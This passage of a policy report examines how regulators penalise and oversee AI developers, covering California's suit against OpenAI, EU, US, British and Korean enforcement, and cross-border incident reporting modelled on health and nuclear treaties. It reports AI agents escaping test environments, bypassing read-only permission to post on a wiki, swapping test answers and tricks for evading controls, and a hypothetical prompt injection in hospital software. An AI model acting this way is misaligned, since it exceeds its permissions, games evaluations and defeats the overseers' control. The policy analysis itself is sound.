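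Bonta has not explained the choice in detail, although he said at a press conference that new technology does not put its makers above the law. SB 53 would have been a poor basis for this case. The July attack may not meet the law's definition of a critical safety incident, and even if it did, the maximum penalty for failing to report it would be $1 million. SB 53's penalty section also doesn't provide for an injunction, which is the remedy most likely to change how OpenAI runs its tests.

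Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state does not have to prove that anyone lost money or that OpenAI intended to deceive. The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. At $2,500 per violation, the penalty would be $200,000 if the court counted eighty escapes and $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled users. In 2022, a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 per violation under the same statute and the state's false advertising law.

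The nuisance claim is less predictable. California has to show that OpenAI substantially and unreasonably interfered with a right the public shares. OpenAI can argue that the July attack affected only one company and that OpenAI has since repaired its test environment. Local governments in California won a comparable case against three companies that promoted lead paint for homes, and a 2017 appeal ruling made the companies pay toward removing it. But the danger in those homes was physical and still present. Bonta will need evidence that OpenAI's current tests remain unsafe, and the company has so far refused to provide much of it.

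A violation of SB 53 may be easier to prove from published documents. In September, the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI promises in its published framework to give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. OpenAI has released several models since May without publishing those tiers. It says it is confident that it complies with SB 53 and that a separate, older framework remains the foundation of its safety work.

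If a court agreed with the Midas Project, the fine for three violations would be at most $3 million. The case would also show a weakness in SB 53. The law punishes companies for breaking safety promises they write themselves, so a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

Other states have sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June, accusing the company of releasing ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe, according to Barmann. Boone counts at least eight states with lawsuits over harm to children and dangerous advice from ChatGPT. Like California's case, these suits can proceed before lawmakers agree on AI rules, but different judges may reach different conclusions about the same company's duties.

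### Evidence on whether fines deter

No one can yet measure whether AI fines deter misconduct. The closest evidence on late reports comes from data protection, where EU law gives companies 72 hours to report a serious breach.

In 2019, Booking.com reported the theft of more than 4,000 customers' data 22 days late, and the Dutch authority fined it €475,000. The fine was less than 0.2% of the legal maximum, which was 2% of the group's turnover, or roughly €270 million. In 2020, Ireland fined Twitter €450,000 for a late report, which was also less than 1% of the maximum.

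If the Commission were equally lenient, the developer with €20 billion in turnover would pay about €1 million for its late report instead of €600 million. The developer would then profit from staying silent even if the Commission were certain to find out. A serious AI incident would probably bring a larger fine than Booking.com's, but the statutory maximum is a poor guide to what a company should expect to pay.

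Companies respond to the prospect of fines, at least for a while. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, found that websites cut their use of outside technology companies by about 15% for EU visitors just after the EU's data protection law took effect in May 2018, but usage returned to its earlier level by the end of the year. The first large fine, against Google, came only in January 2019. This suggests that websites took the threat less seriously when no penalties followed, although they may have found lawful ways to bring those companies back.

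Competition law has much larger fines, but they still may not deter enough violations. Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, estimated that an American cartel had a 13% to 17% chance of getting caught in a given year. Connor and Lande (2012) concluded in *Cartels as Rational Business Strategy* that US penalties were only 9% to 21% of the level needed to protect victims. Their estimate depends on how much cartels overcharge, which economists dispute.

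Raising the chance of detection can work better than raising the fine. In 1993, the US Department of Justice expanded its leniency policy, promising immunity to the first cartel member that confesses. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) estimated that leniency increased the detection of cartels by 62% and reduced the formation of new ones by 59%. AI developers rarely have an accomplice who might confess first. The nearest equivalents are employees, outside testers and the companies that AI agents attack, so protecting whistleblowers is a useful addition to fines.

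Fines also fall mainly on shareholders, while executives decide whether to report. Uber hid a 2016 data breach for a year and paid the hackers $100,000. The company later paid US states $148 million, and a jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation. Under the AI reporting rules in the penalty table, executives cannot be imprisoned for hiding an incident. The FRONTIER Act allows prison only for people who wilfully defy an emergency order.

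### Whether large penalties discourage disclosure

A large fine for a safety failure gives a company a reason to hide it, while a separate penalty for silence does the opposite.

Data protection authorities have often based most of a penalty on the failure itself rather than on how it was reported. In December 2024, Ireland fined Meta €251 million over a 2018 breach that affected 29 million Facebook accounts, and only €11 million was for an incomplete report and poor records of the breach. A company could conclude from these figures that admitting a failure exposes it to the larger fine.

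Even so, companies facing large fines have continued to report data breaches. The law firm DLA Piper counted an average of 363 breach notifications a day across Europe in the year to January 2025, up from 335 a year earlier. The count doesn't show how many breaches companies hid, and it includes many small breaches that carried little risk of a fine.

Article 101 of the AI Act could create the same problem because it has a single 3% ceiling on fines for both unsafe conduct and missing reports. If the Commission fined a serious safety failure at the maximum and applied the ceiling to the whole case, it couldn't add a penalty for hiding the failure. The factors national authorities must consider under Article 99 include whether the company reported its own breach. Article 101 doesn't list this factor, though it requires fines to be proportionate. The Commission could solve much of the problem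 by publishing a fixed discount on fines for prompt and complete reports, as it does for cartel members that cooperate.

### When an order is better than a fine

A fine does not itself fix the underlying problem, such as a faulty test environment. In 2019, Facebook paid the Federal Trade Commission $5 billion for breaking a 2012 privacy order. The fine was about 9% of the previous year's revenue, three times the EU's percentage ceiling for fines on providers of general-purpose models. Facebook's share price still rose when news of the settlement came out, apparently because investors cared more that the company could keep its business model.

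An order can deal directly with the cause of an incident. After the July incident, for example, an authority could have required OpenAI to disconnect any test automatically when an agent reached the internet, and to stop testing until someone had investigated the alarm. These measures would have cost much less than €600 million and done more to prevent another attack. Orders also suit young developers, whose turnover may be small compared with their investor funding.

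Officials need technical knowledge to write a good order, and a detailed one may be obsolete within months. An order works better if it specifies the result, such as keeping agents off outside networks, and lets the developer choose the method. Facebook's breach of its 2012 order shows that the authority also needs independent checks and a credible penalty for disobedience.

A daily penalty fits this purpose because it stops growing when the company complies. The EU's Digital Services Act allows daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million a day for a company with annual turnover of €20 billion. Article 101 of the AI Act mentions periodic penalties but sets no rate, so the Commission may have to rely on a single large fine. In California, a judge who grants an injunction against OpenAI could appoint an outside expert to inspect its tests and report to the court.

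## Dividing the work among AI, sector, state and national regulators

By late 2026, the EU AI Office, California's attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had each demanded information from OpenAI about safety incidents. They work under different laws, and none leads the others. How lawmakers divide authority over AI determines whether such overlaps occur.

Lawmakers can divide AI oversight by what is regulated, with one body for general-purpose models and others for the applications that companies build on them. They can also divide it by sector, so that a medical regulator handles AI in hospitals and a financial regulator handles it in banks, or by level of government, such as between the US federal government and the states. Most places combine these methods, often by adding AI to the work of existing bodies. Schwab and colleagues found that four in five of the governance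 bodies in the twenty jurisdictions they studied had mandates older than general-purpose AI.

Suppose a bank's chatbot rejects loan applicants because of where they were born. The fault might lie in the model, in the software a supplier built around it, or in the bank's instructions. The model's developer, the supplier and the bank may each answer to a different authority, and the first authority to investigate may find that the cause lies with a company it can't question.

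### How the EU divides the work

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and national market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems. Data protection authorities still handle personal data, medical device authorities handle devices, and cybersecurity agencies handle attacks on networks. Some of these regulators also enforce the AI Act. For example, unless a member state decides otherwise, the authority that checks medical devices also enforces the Act's rules for the AI inside them.

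Member states have organised this national layer differently. Spain created a dedicated AI agency, while Ireland gave the work to 15 existing bodies.

The AI Omnibus moved part of the national authorities' work to the AI Office in Brussels. The change took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. The Office now has sole charge of most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and of AI in very large online platforms and search engines. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force, strengthening AI Office oversight* adds that the first group includes systems and models made by different companies in the same corporate group. Otherwise, a developer could have avoided the Office's oversight by putting its model in one subsidiary and its chatbot in another.

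CADE also lists the exceptions, which include regulated products, law enforcement, border management, courts and some financial institutions.

| AI system | Supervisor under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A chatbot from the company that made its model | AI Office |
| An AI feature inside a very large online platform | AI Office |
| A customer service chatbot built on another company's model | National authority |
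| A medical device, even if its maker also made the model | National authority, usually the medical device regulator |
| A system that police, border guards or courts use | National authority |

Two companies selling similar chatbots can have different supervisors because one built its own model and the other licensed it. The advantage is that the AI Office can trace a fault from the product to the model without asking another authority for help.

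### One hospital failure and six reports

Suppose in October 2028 an EU hospital uses triage software to rank patients by urgency. The software counts as a medical device, and a specialist company built it on another developer's general-purpose model with systemic risk. An attacker hides instructions in a referral letter. The software sends patient records to an outside address and moves several patients down the queue, and one of them dies. While checking the records, the hospital finds that the software has ranked patients with foreign names lower for months.

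| Who reports | To whom | What they report | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | National cybersecurity response team or authority | The attack | NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive |
| Hospital | Data protection authority | The leaked records | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) |
| Hospital | Software company, then the market surveillance authority | The death and the discrimination | AI Act, Article 26 |
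| Software company | Medical device authority | The death | Medical Device Regulation |
| Software company | The authority that the country has chosen for AI reports about devices | The discrimination | AI Act, Article 73 |
| Model developer | AI Office | The model's part in the incident | AI Act, Article 55 |

The example is set in 2028 because the AI Act's main rules for regulated products start in August of that year. It assumes that lawmakers don't adopt the Commission's December 2025 proposal to exempt medical devices from most of those rules.

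The first notice, about the cyberattack, is due within 24 hours. The authority that hears about the discrimination must also notify the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality body. The police may want to know about the attacker.

Some of these reports may reach the same office, since the medical device regulator will often also be the market surveillance authority. It could then receive reports of the death from the hospital under one law and from the software company under another. Read literally, the AI Act requires the hospital to report the death but exempts the software company.

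The same hidden instructions might work on hundreds of other products that use the same model, and the AI Office is the body best placed to warn their makers. The larger problem is that the Office depends on the model developer for news of the attack, and the developer may learn of it only if the software company tells it. The hospital has no duty to contact the Office. National authorities could fix this by sending the Office any report that names a general-purpose model on the day they receive it.

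### The EU's plan for a single reporting point

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports, to be run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. An organisation would file once, and the system would send the information to the authorities responsible under several laws, including GDPR and NIS2.

The proposal covers neither the AI Act nor the Medical Device Regulation, so the hospital in the example could combine only two of its six reports. The AI Omnibus has become law, but the proposal is in a separate bill that was still under negotiation in July 2026. ENISA would have 18 months after that bill's adoption to prepare the system, so the entry point is unlikely to open before 2028.

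Adding the AI Act would be worthwhile, but even with a common form, the laws would still have different definitions and deadlines. The hospital's lawyers would still have to decide which laws applied before they could fill it in. A shared system would also attract hackers, because it would hold descriptions of unrepaired weaknesses at thousands of organisations.

### Why an older law reached Grok first

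Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

The Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA). It could not yet use the AI Act, because the AI Office's enforcement powers would not start for another six months. The DSA already required X to assess the risks of a major new feature before launching it, and the Commission began investigating whether X had done this for Grok.

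The Commission also had officials who knew the company. Lawfare notes that they opened their first case against X within months of the DSA's duties taking effect in 2023, and that the DSA team had more staff than the AI Office and years of experience with competition cases. They had fined X €120 million in December 2025 for other breaches.

The DSA case covers only Grok's functions on X, not the separate Grok app or how xAI, Grok's developer, trained the model. In the same affair, Ireland's data protection authority opened an inquiry into X's use of personal data, and California's attorney general investigated xAI.

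EU lawmakers then used the AI Omnibus to ban AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2026 as the start date for the prohibitions. If the same thing happened now, the AI Office could act against the chatbot while the Commission's DSA officials pursued the platform. When a new kind of harm appears, an older law is often the only one ready to use, and lawmakers can learn from the case what the newer law lacks.

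### Federal agencies and states in the US

No US agency has general authority over AI models, but federal regulators cover AI in their own sectors. For example, the Food and Drug Administration regulates AI in medical devices, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices in most industries.

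State laws fill part of the gap. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, and every state also has general laws. The California Attorney General (2025) wrote to congressional leaders that AI companies must follow the state's consumer protection, privacy and civil rights laws like any other business. A year later, the Attorney General's office sued OpenAI under laws of this kind.

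Developers and the Trump administration want Congress to preempt, or override, many state AI rules. In 2025, the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to withhold some federal funding from states whose laws they considered onerous.

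An executive order alone can't cancel a state law, so this approach relied on lawsuits, federal agencies and financial pressure. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, separately opposed the federal communications regulator's attempts to override state AI laws.

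According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House would let states keep general laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. But it argues that states should not regulate AI development, which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for national security.

A good argument for national testing rules is that a developer trains one model for the whole country, so three states with different rules could impose three sets of costs without making the model any safer. But Congress has not yet passed a national rule, and overriding state rules without one would leave developers with fewer duties than they have now.

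In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that combined an override of state laws with federal duties. It would have replaced California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 with a federal version, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Trahan's office. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

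On 16 June, 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to drop the override. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) describes their warning that a freeze would prevent them from acting while AI advanced quickly. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but said Congress should not pass it as written. The institute recommended a narrower override and somewhat stronger federal powers.

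### The FRONTIER Act's override

The sponsors narrowed the override before they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Trahan's office announced that Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the draft, supported the revised bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the House referred the bill to committee on 23 July.

Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding catastrophic risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, regulate organisations that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own agencies. California could therefore continue its lawsuit against OpenAI, but it would probably lose SB 53's reporting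 rules.

The word "new" could refer to any duty that federal law doesn't impose, or only to duties that states adopt after the Act passes. SB 53 might survive under the second interpretation, although that would defeat much of the sponsors' purpose.

The override would also cover more companies than the federal duties that replace the state rules. Only companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to report incidents to the federal government. But Section 9 treats anyone who builds or trains an AI model as a developer, and its clause on reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" of any size. A state therefore could not require the developer of a smaller model to report a loss of control, and the federal government would not require it either. A court might read the clause more narrowly because its heading refers to "frontier AI".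 Congress could remove the doubt by limiting the override to companies that have a federal duty to report.

The June draft's override would have lasted three years, but Section 9 has no expiry date. The bill also omits the draft's whistleblower protections, as described in Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. California's protections would probably remain in force, since they don't fall clearly into any of the three areas.

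States would get access to federal reports in exchange for giving up their own rules. Any state attorney general could opt in to receive incident reports and developers' regular summaries of the risks from using models internally. The bill doesn't restrict the use of these reports as evidence, and an attorney general who had opted in could sue for penalties and an injunction. States with no law on frontier models would gain a lot from this.

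The federal government could take over such a case, however. If the US Attorney General sued first, no state could sue the same company over the same violations until that case ended. If a state sued first, its case would stop when the Attorney General sued, and could resume only if a court dismissed the federal claims "without a binding resolution on the merits". An administration that favoured a developer could therefore sue it, settle for a small sum and perhaps end the state's case too. Congress could prevent this by letting the state object to a settlement before a judge approved it.

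### Sector regulators in Britain and inspectors in South Korea

Britain has no general AI law and relies on its existing regulators. Ofcom, the communications regulator, covers online platforms, the Information Commissioner's Office covers personal data, and other bodies cover medicines, finance and workplaces. Four of these regulators coordinate their digital work through a joint forum, but nobody can direct their work on AI.

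The Grok affair exposed a gap in this arrangement. Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026, two weeks before the Commission did. Ofcom later said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service, because Britain's Online Safety Act covers only some chatbots. The Information Commissioner's Office could investigate both X and xAI, but only over their use of personal data.

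Britain would have a similar problem with an incident during testing. Schwab and colleagues cite a July 2026 disclosure by the country's AI Security Institute that, across ten test runs, it had recorded 19 cases of agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people. A company that lost data in such a case could go to the police or the data protection regulator. But no British regulator has the specific job of finding out why the agents did it.

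South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, gives one ministry broad investigative powers. Science ministry officials who suspect a violation can demand documents, enter a company's premises and inspect its records. They can then order the company to correct the problem. The EU AI Office has no right to enter a company's premises when it investigates a general-purpose model.

The Korean law is weaker in other respects. Its maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000). The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year and said it would investigate during that period only in exceptional cases, such as a death. The same ministry promotes the country's AI industry, so it has a reason to avoid embarrassing a successful company. Japan's 2025 AI law is milder still. It has no fines, but it lets the government study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights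 and advise the companies involved.

### Staff, money and missing authorities

The AI Office had more than 125 employees in 2025, but only 36 work in the unit that supervises the most capable models. The Office began with about €46.5 million, less than half the £100 million that Britain gave the forerunner of its AI Security Institute in 2023. Britain was funding tests and research, whereas the AI Office must also write guidance, answer companies and prepare cases that can withstand a court challenge. Before the Omnibus passed, Lawfare warned that the extra systems would worsen the Office's staff shortage.

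European Union member states had until August 2025 to designate their national authorities, and many missed the deadline. These delays were among the reasons for the AI Omnibus, *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026). Until a country designates an authority, a company may not know where to send a report, and someone harmed by a prohibited AI practice may have nowhere to complain.

In the United States, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had a $15 million appropriation in 2026, according to the FAQ from Trahan's office. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year and let CAISI pay technical experts more than the ordinary federal pay scale, whose maximum is just under $200,000. The FRONTIER Act contains neither provision. It would create an Under Secretary to review every developer's incident report and license outside assessors, but its only funding would come from registration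 fees, which would cover the cost of registration.

Higher pay wouldn't solve the whole recruitment problem. AI companies can offer several times a government salary as well as shares, and a good conflict-of-interest rule requires new officials to sell them. EU institutions also normally hire only EU citizens, which excludes many researchers in London and San Francisco. Secondments and short contracts would help, provided people don't investigate a company they have just left or are about to join.

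### One strong regulator or several

The main argument for a single regulator is that experts are scarce. If each of the 27 EU countries hired five people who could test a frontier model, they would need 135 in total, nearly four times the staff of the AI Office unit, and most would have little to do between incidents. A central team would see more cases and could compare failures across companies.

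A single regulator is also easier to influence, because a developer has to win over only one set of officials. European data protection shows how other authorities can correct a lenient one. Ireland supervises many large technology companies under GDPR because their European headquarters are there. In December 2020, it proposed fining WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million for telling users too little about how it handled their data. Regulators in other countries objected, and a joint board made Ireland reconsider, which raised the final fine to €225 million in 2021.

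That correction took time, since the case had begun in 2018. Lawfare argues that central enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models avoids the fragmentation that has slowed GDPR cases. This is probably true, but central enforcement also means that no other regulator can make the Commission reconsider a weak decision about a model. Courts are much less likely to hear a case about a fine the Commission never imposed than an appeal from a company that thinks its fine is too high.

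Several regulators can also fine a company for the same incident. According to Lawfare, the maximum fines are 6% of worldwide turnover under the DSA, 4% under GDPR and 3% under the AI Act for developers of general-purpose models. A company that broke all three laws in one incident could in theory owe 13%.

EU law limits, but doesn't forbid, two regulators punishing the same conduct. In 2022, the Court of Justice ruled on the case of bpost, a Belgian postal company fined by both the postal regulator and the competition authority over the same discounts. The court held that two authorities may penalise the same conduct if their laws have different aims, the company could have foreseen both cases, the authorities coordinate closely, and the total penalty is proportionate. An AI company that leaked medical records and also misled its supervisor about safety tests would have little ground to object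 to two fines, but it would be harder to justify fining a company twice for sending the same late report to two offices.

Overlap has been useful so far because each regulator has powers the other lacks. California can question OpenAI's executives under oath but has no express power to test its models, while the AI Office can test models but can't compel testimony. A merged body would have both powers only if lawmakers wrote a new law, and the existing investigations would slow down while they wrote it.

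A better arrangement would centralise technical expertise and leave existing regulators' powers in place. One technical team would test models and analyse logs for any authority that asked, and the law would name a lead authority for each kind of incident. In the hospital example, the medical device regulator would lead because a patient died. The AI Office's specialists would find out how the hidden instructions worked and warn other companies that use the model, and the data protection authority would use the same findings to deal with the leaked records.

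## Reporting, inspection and response across borders

A country can name a lead authority for AI incidents within its own borders, but that authority can't search an office or question a witness abroad, and an incident can easily involve four or five countries.

### The website in Graz

In May 2026, OpenAI's agents began using DseWiki, a little-used German-language website for programmers, as a message board. They had permission to read the site but not to post on it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). They got around that restriction and posted about 18,000 messages. Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026) reports that the agents exchanged answers to test questions and tricks for escaping OpenAI's controls.

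DseWiki's administrator, Helmut Leitner, lives in Graz, Austria, although many news reports called the site German. OpenAI is in San Francisco, and The Jerusalem Post's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked German website, company reveals* reports that much of the activity came from Microsoft's cloud service. *OpenAIs Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes traces of the same agents on more than 20 other sites, including link-shortening services at American and Canadian universities and text-sharing services in Poland.

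OpenAI's staff seem to have noticed the agents' posts long before Leitner did. Someone using an OpenAI address first opened the wiki on 21 June, and the agents stopped posting the next day. Leitner learned of the posts on 27 August, 67 days after that first visit, when independent researchers contacted him. He told Euractiv that he had not gone to a European regulator because he didn't know which one was responsible (*Quand les agents d'OpenAI prennent le contrôle de votre site web*).

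Each authority he might have contacted had only part of what it needed. Austrian police could open a case, but the records of what OpenAI knew were in the United States. Formal requests for evidence between countries often take months and normally require a suspected crime, whereas Reuters, as quoted by Cornelißen, found the agents' behaviour in some ways "closer to spam" than to hacking. The EU AI Office could write to OpenAI, but its enforcement powers began only in August. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the EU code's deadlines cover security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents fits neither category well.

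US authorities could reach OpenAI and its records, but *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) notes that no US law required the company to disclose the incident. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said it refused to answer. Cornelißen describes a three-page reply to Congress on 31 August, with a footnote that mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities" but did not name the wiki.

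OpenAI had filed an incident report with the EU by 7 September, but it probably concerned Hugging Face rather than the wiki. The Commission might not have shared even a report about the wiki. The AI Act does not require the Commission to warn Canada, or require OpenAI to warn the owner of an affected website.

The damage was small, and Leitner compared the experience to an attack by internet trolls. But the same gaps would exist if agents had entered a hospital's network in Graz. Governments have faced this problem before with disease, radiation and weapons.

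### How countries report disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations are binding rules on outbreaks and other health dangers that can cross borders. They apply to 196 states, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) release *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025). Each state names an office, called its focal point, that WHO can contact at any time.

When something alarming happens, national officials answer four questions, which Bahrain's Ministry of Health sets out in a flowchart:

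1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. Officials should assess urgent reports within 48 hours, so a notice can take three days from the first report. For a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, the state must notify WHO of even a single case, without going through the questions.

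Under the regulations, as set out in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), WHO at first uses a notice only to check the event and offer help, and does not make it generally available to other states. If WHO believes the event is an international emergency, it consults the country concerned. If they can't agree within 48 hours, WHO's director-general takes advice from an expert committee and decides. The director-general then issues non-binding recommendations, which expire after three months unless renewed.

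If WHO learns of an outbreak from doctors or the press before the country reports it, it can ask the country to confirm, and the country must give a first reply within 24 hours. The country may refuse WHO's offer of help, but WHO should then share what it knows with other states if the danger is large enough. WHO cannot fine anyone or enter a country uninvited.

This system has failed in two ways that matter for AI. First, on 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health authority. WHO asked for information the next day and received it on 3 January, later than the rules allow. Second, when South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, other countries banned flights from southern Africa within days, against WHO's advice. The bans gave governments a reason to report the next variant more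 slowly.

### The four questions applied to AI

With small changes, an AI oversight body could use the same test. The question about health would cover harm of any kind, and the question about travel and trade would become whether other countries are likely to block the model or service. The table applies the adapted test to the wiki, the July attack on Hugging Face and a hypothetical research model that escapes its test environment but stays inside the developer's network.

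| Question | Agents on DseWiki | Attack on Hugging Face | Contained escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious impact? | No | Arguable | No |
| Unusual or unexpected? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk of spread to other countries? | Yes, with traces in at least four | Yes, since the agents also entered accounts on other services | No |
| Risk that other countries restrict the model? | Unlikely | Possible | No |
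| Result | Notify | Notify | No notice |

The test handles the wiki case better than harm-based definitions do, because an event can qualify by meeting two criteria other than seriousness. It also keeps purely internal events out of the international system. If OpenAI had told an American focal point about the wiki on 22 June, with 48 hours allowed for assessment and 24 for notice, Austria could have heard by 25 June, two months before Leitner did.

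That example depends on a duty that didn't exist. A state can only pass on what it knows, so an international duty to notify also requires a national duty for developers to report to the state. A right like WHO's to act on outside reports would help where the national duty is weak. When researchers published their findings about the wiki on 4 September, an international body with that right could have asked the US government for an answer within a day.

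The second question will become less useful over time. Escapes by AI agents were a surprise in July, but California's complaint against OpenAI already mentions more than 80 losses of control. If officials come to regard such events as normal, they will answer "no" and send fewer notices while the problem grows. An AI version should ask whether the event was outside the developer's control, because the answer doesn't depend on how often such events happen.

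It would also need a list of events that always require notification. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) bases its triggers for immediate escalation, such as stolen model weights, on the list in the health rules.

### Early notice and help after nuclear accidents

The Soviet Union did not tell its neighbours about the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. Workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later, and Moscow confirmed the accident that evening. Five months afterwards, governments adopted two conventions under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

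Under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, a state must give notice "forthwith" if an accident has released radiation, or is likely to, and the radiation may cross a border in amounts that could matter for another country's safety. The state must tell the countries that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, what happened, when and where. It must then give them the details they need to protect people, such as the likely cause, the amount released and the weather.

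Under the companion convention on assistance, a country in trouble can ask the agency or any other state for experts and equipment. The other state quickly decides whether it can help and on what terms, including who pays. The requesting country remains in charge on its own territory. The convention saves time in an emergency because governments have already settled questions such as the legal protection of foreign experts.

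Neither convention lets the agency inspect an accident site without permission or sets a penalty for failing to report one. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear plant. Russia denied responsibility, and no country has admitted to the release.

The assistance convention may be the more useful model for AI. Only a few countries have specialists who can read thousands of agents' transcripts, and a government that discovers a stolen model on its servers may need them that night. An agreement could settle in advance who pays, who may see the evidence and whether the visiting experts may take copies home. The word "may" in the notification convention is a problem to avoid, because it leaves the state where the accident happens to judge whether other states could be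 affected. An embarrassed government will be inclined to think that they couldn't.

### What nuclear inspectors may demand

Notification relies on governments telling the truth. Weapons treaties add inspection, because a government that secretly builds a bomb will not report it.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare all their nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors visit declared sites, check the material against the accounts, install seals and cameras, and take samples. If the agency finds the declared information inadequate, it can request a special inspection elsewhere. Many countries have also accepted an additional protocol that gives inspectors access to more places, usually with 24 hours' notice.

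North Korea tested these powers in 1993. It had declared that it separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion, but samples suggested that it had separated plutonium several times, so it probably had more than it admitted. The agency asked to inspect two undeclared sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it would leave the treaty.

The agency could not force its way in. Its governing board found that North Korea had broken its obligations and reported the case to the UN Security Council. In May, the Council called on North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions, and China abstained. North Korea suspended its departure in June after talks with the United States, but left in 2003. The Council imposed broad sanctions only after North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006.

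Even so, the inspectors discovered a false declaration. Without the inspections, other governments would have had only suspicions in 1993 and less reason to start negotiating. The inspectors could not decide what happened to the country that made the declaration.

### Chemical weapons inspections that nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes further on paper. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely inspects the weapons stores and chemical plants that its members declare. Any member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection of any place on the other's territory, declared or not.

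The organisation's executive council can stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive, but only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. The suspected country can't refuse the inspection and must let inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival at its border. It may negotiate limits on what they see, such as covering equipment unrelated to chemical weapons, an arrangement known as managed access.

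In almost thirty years, no member has requested such an inspection. A government that accuses another risks a demand to inspect its own laboratories in return. It may also have to reveal how it obtained its information, and if inspectors find nothing, the accused government can claim to have been cleared. The threat of an inspection may have deterred some cheating, but nobody can tell how much.

The convention's sanctions also depend on governments. Members can suspend a country's rights under the treaty, recommend joint measures against it or take the worst cases to the United Nations. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 after investigators blamed its air force for chemical attacks. In 2017, Russia had used its Security Council veto to end a UN inquiry into who was responsible for such attacks.

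### What states have been willing to accept

| Arrangement | What a state must report | What the international body may inspect | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Health Regulations | Events that meet two of the four criteria, and a few named diseases | Nothing without consent | WHO can tell other states what it knows |
| 1986 notification convention | Accidents that may send significant radiation abroad | Nothing | No penalty |
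| Nuclear safeguards | Nuclear material and sites | Declared sites, and others on request | The agency reports to the Security Council |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemical weapons and certain plants | Declared sites, and any site after a challenge | Suspension of treaty rights, joint measures by states or referral to the UN |

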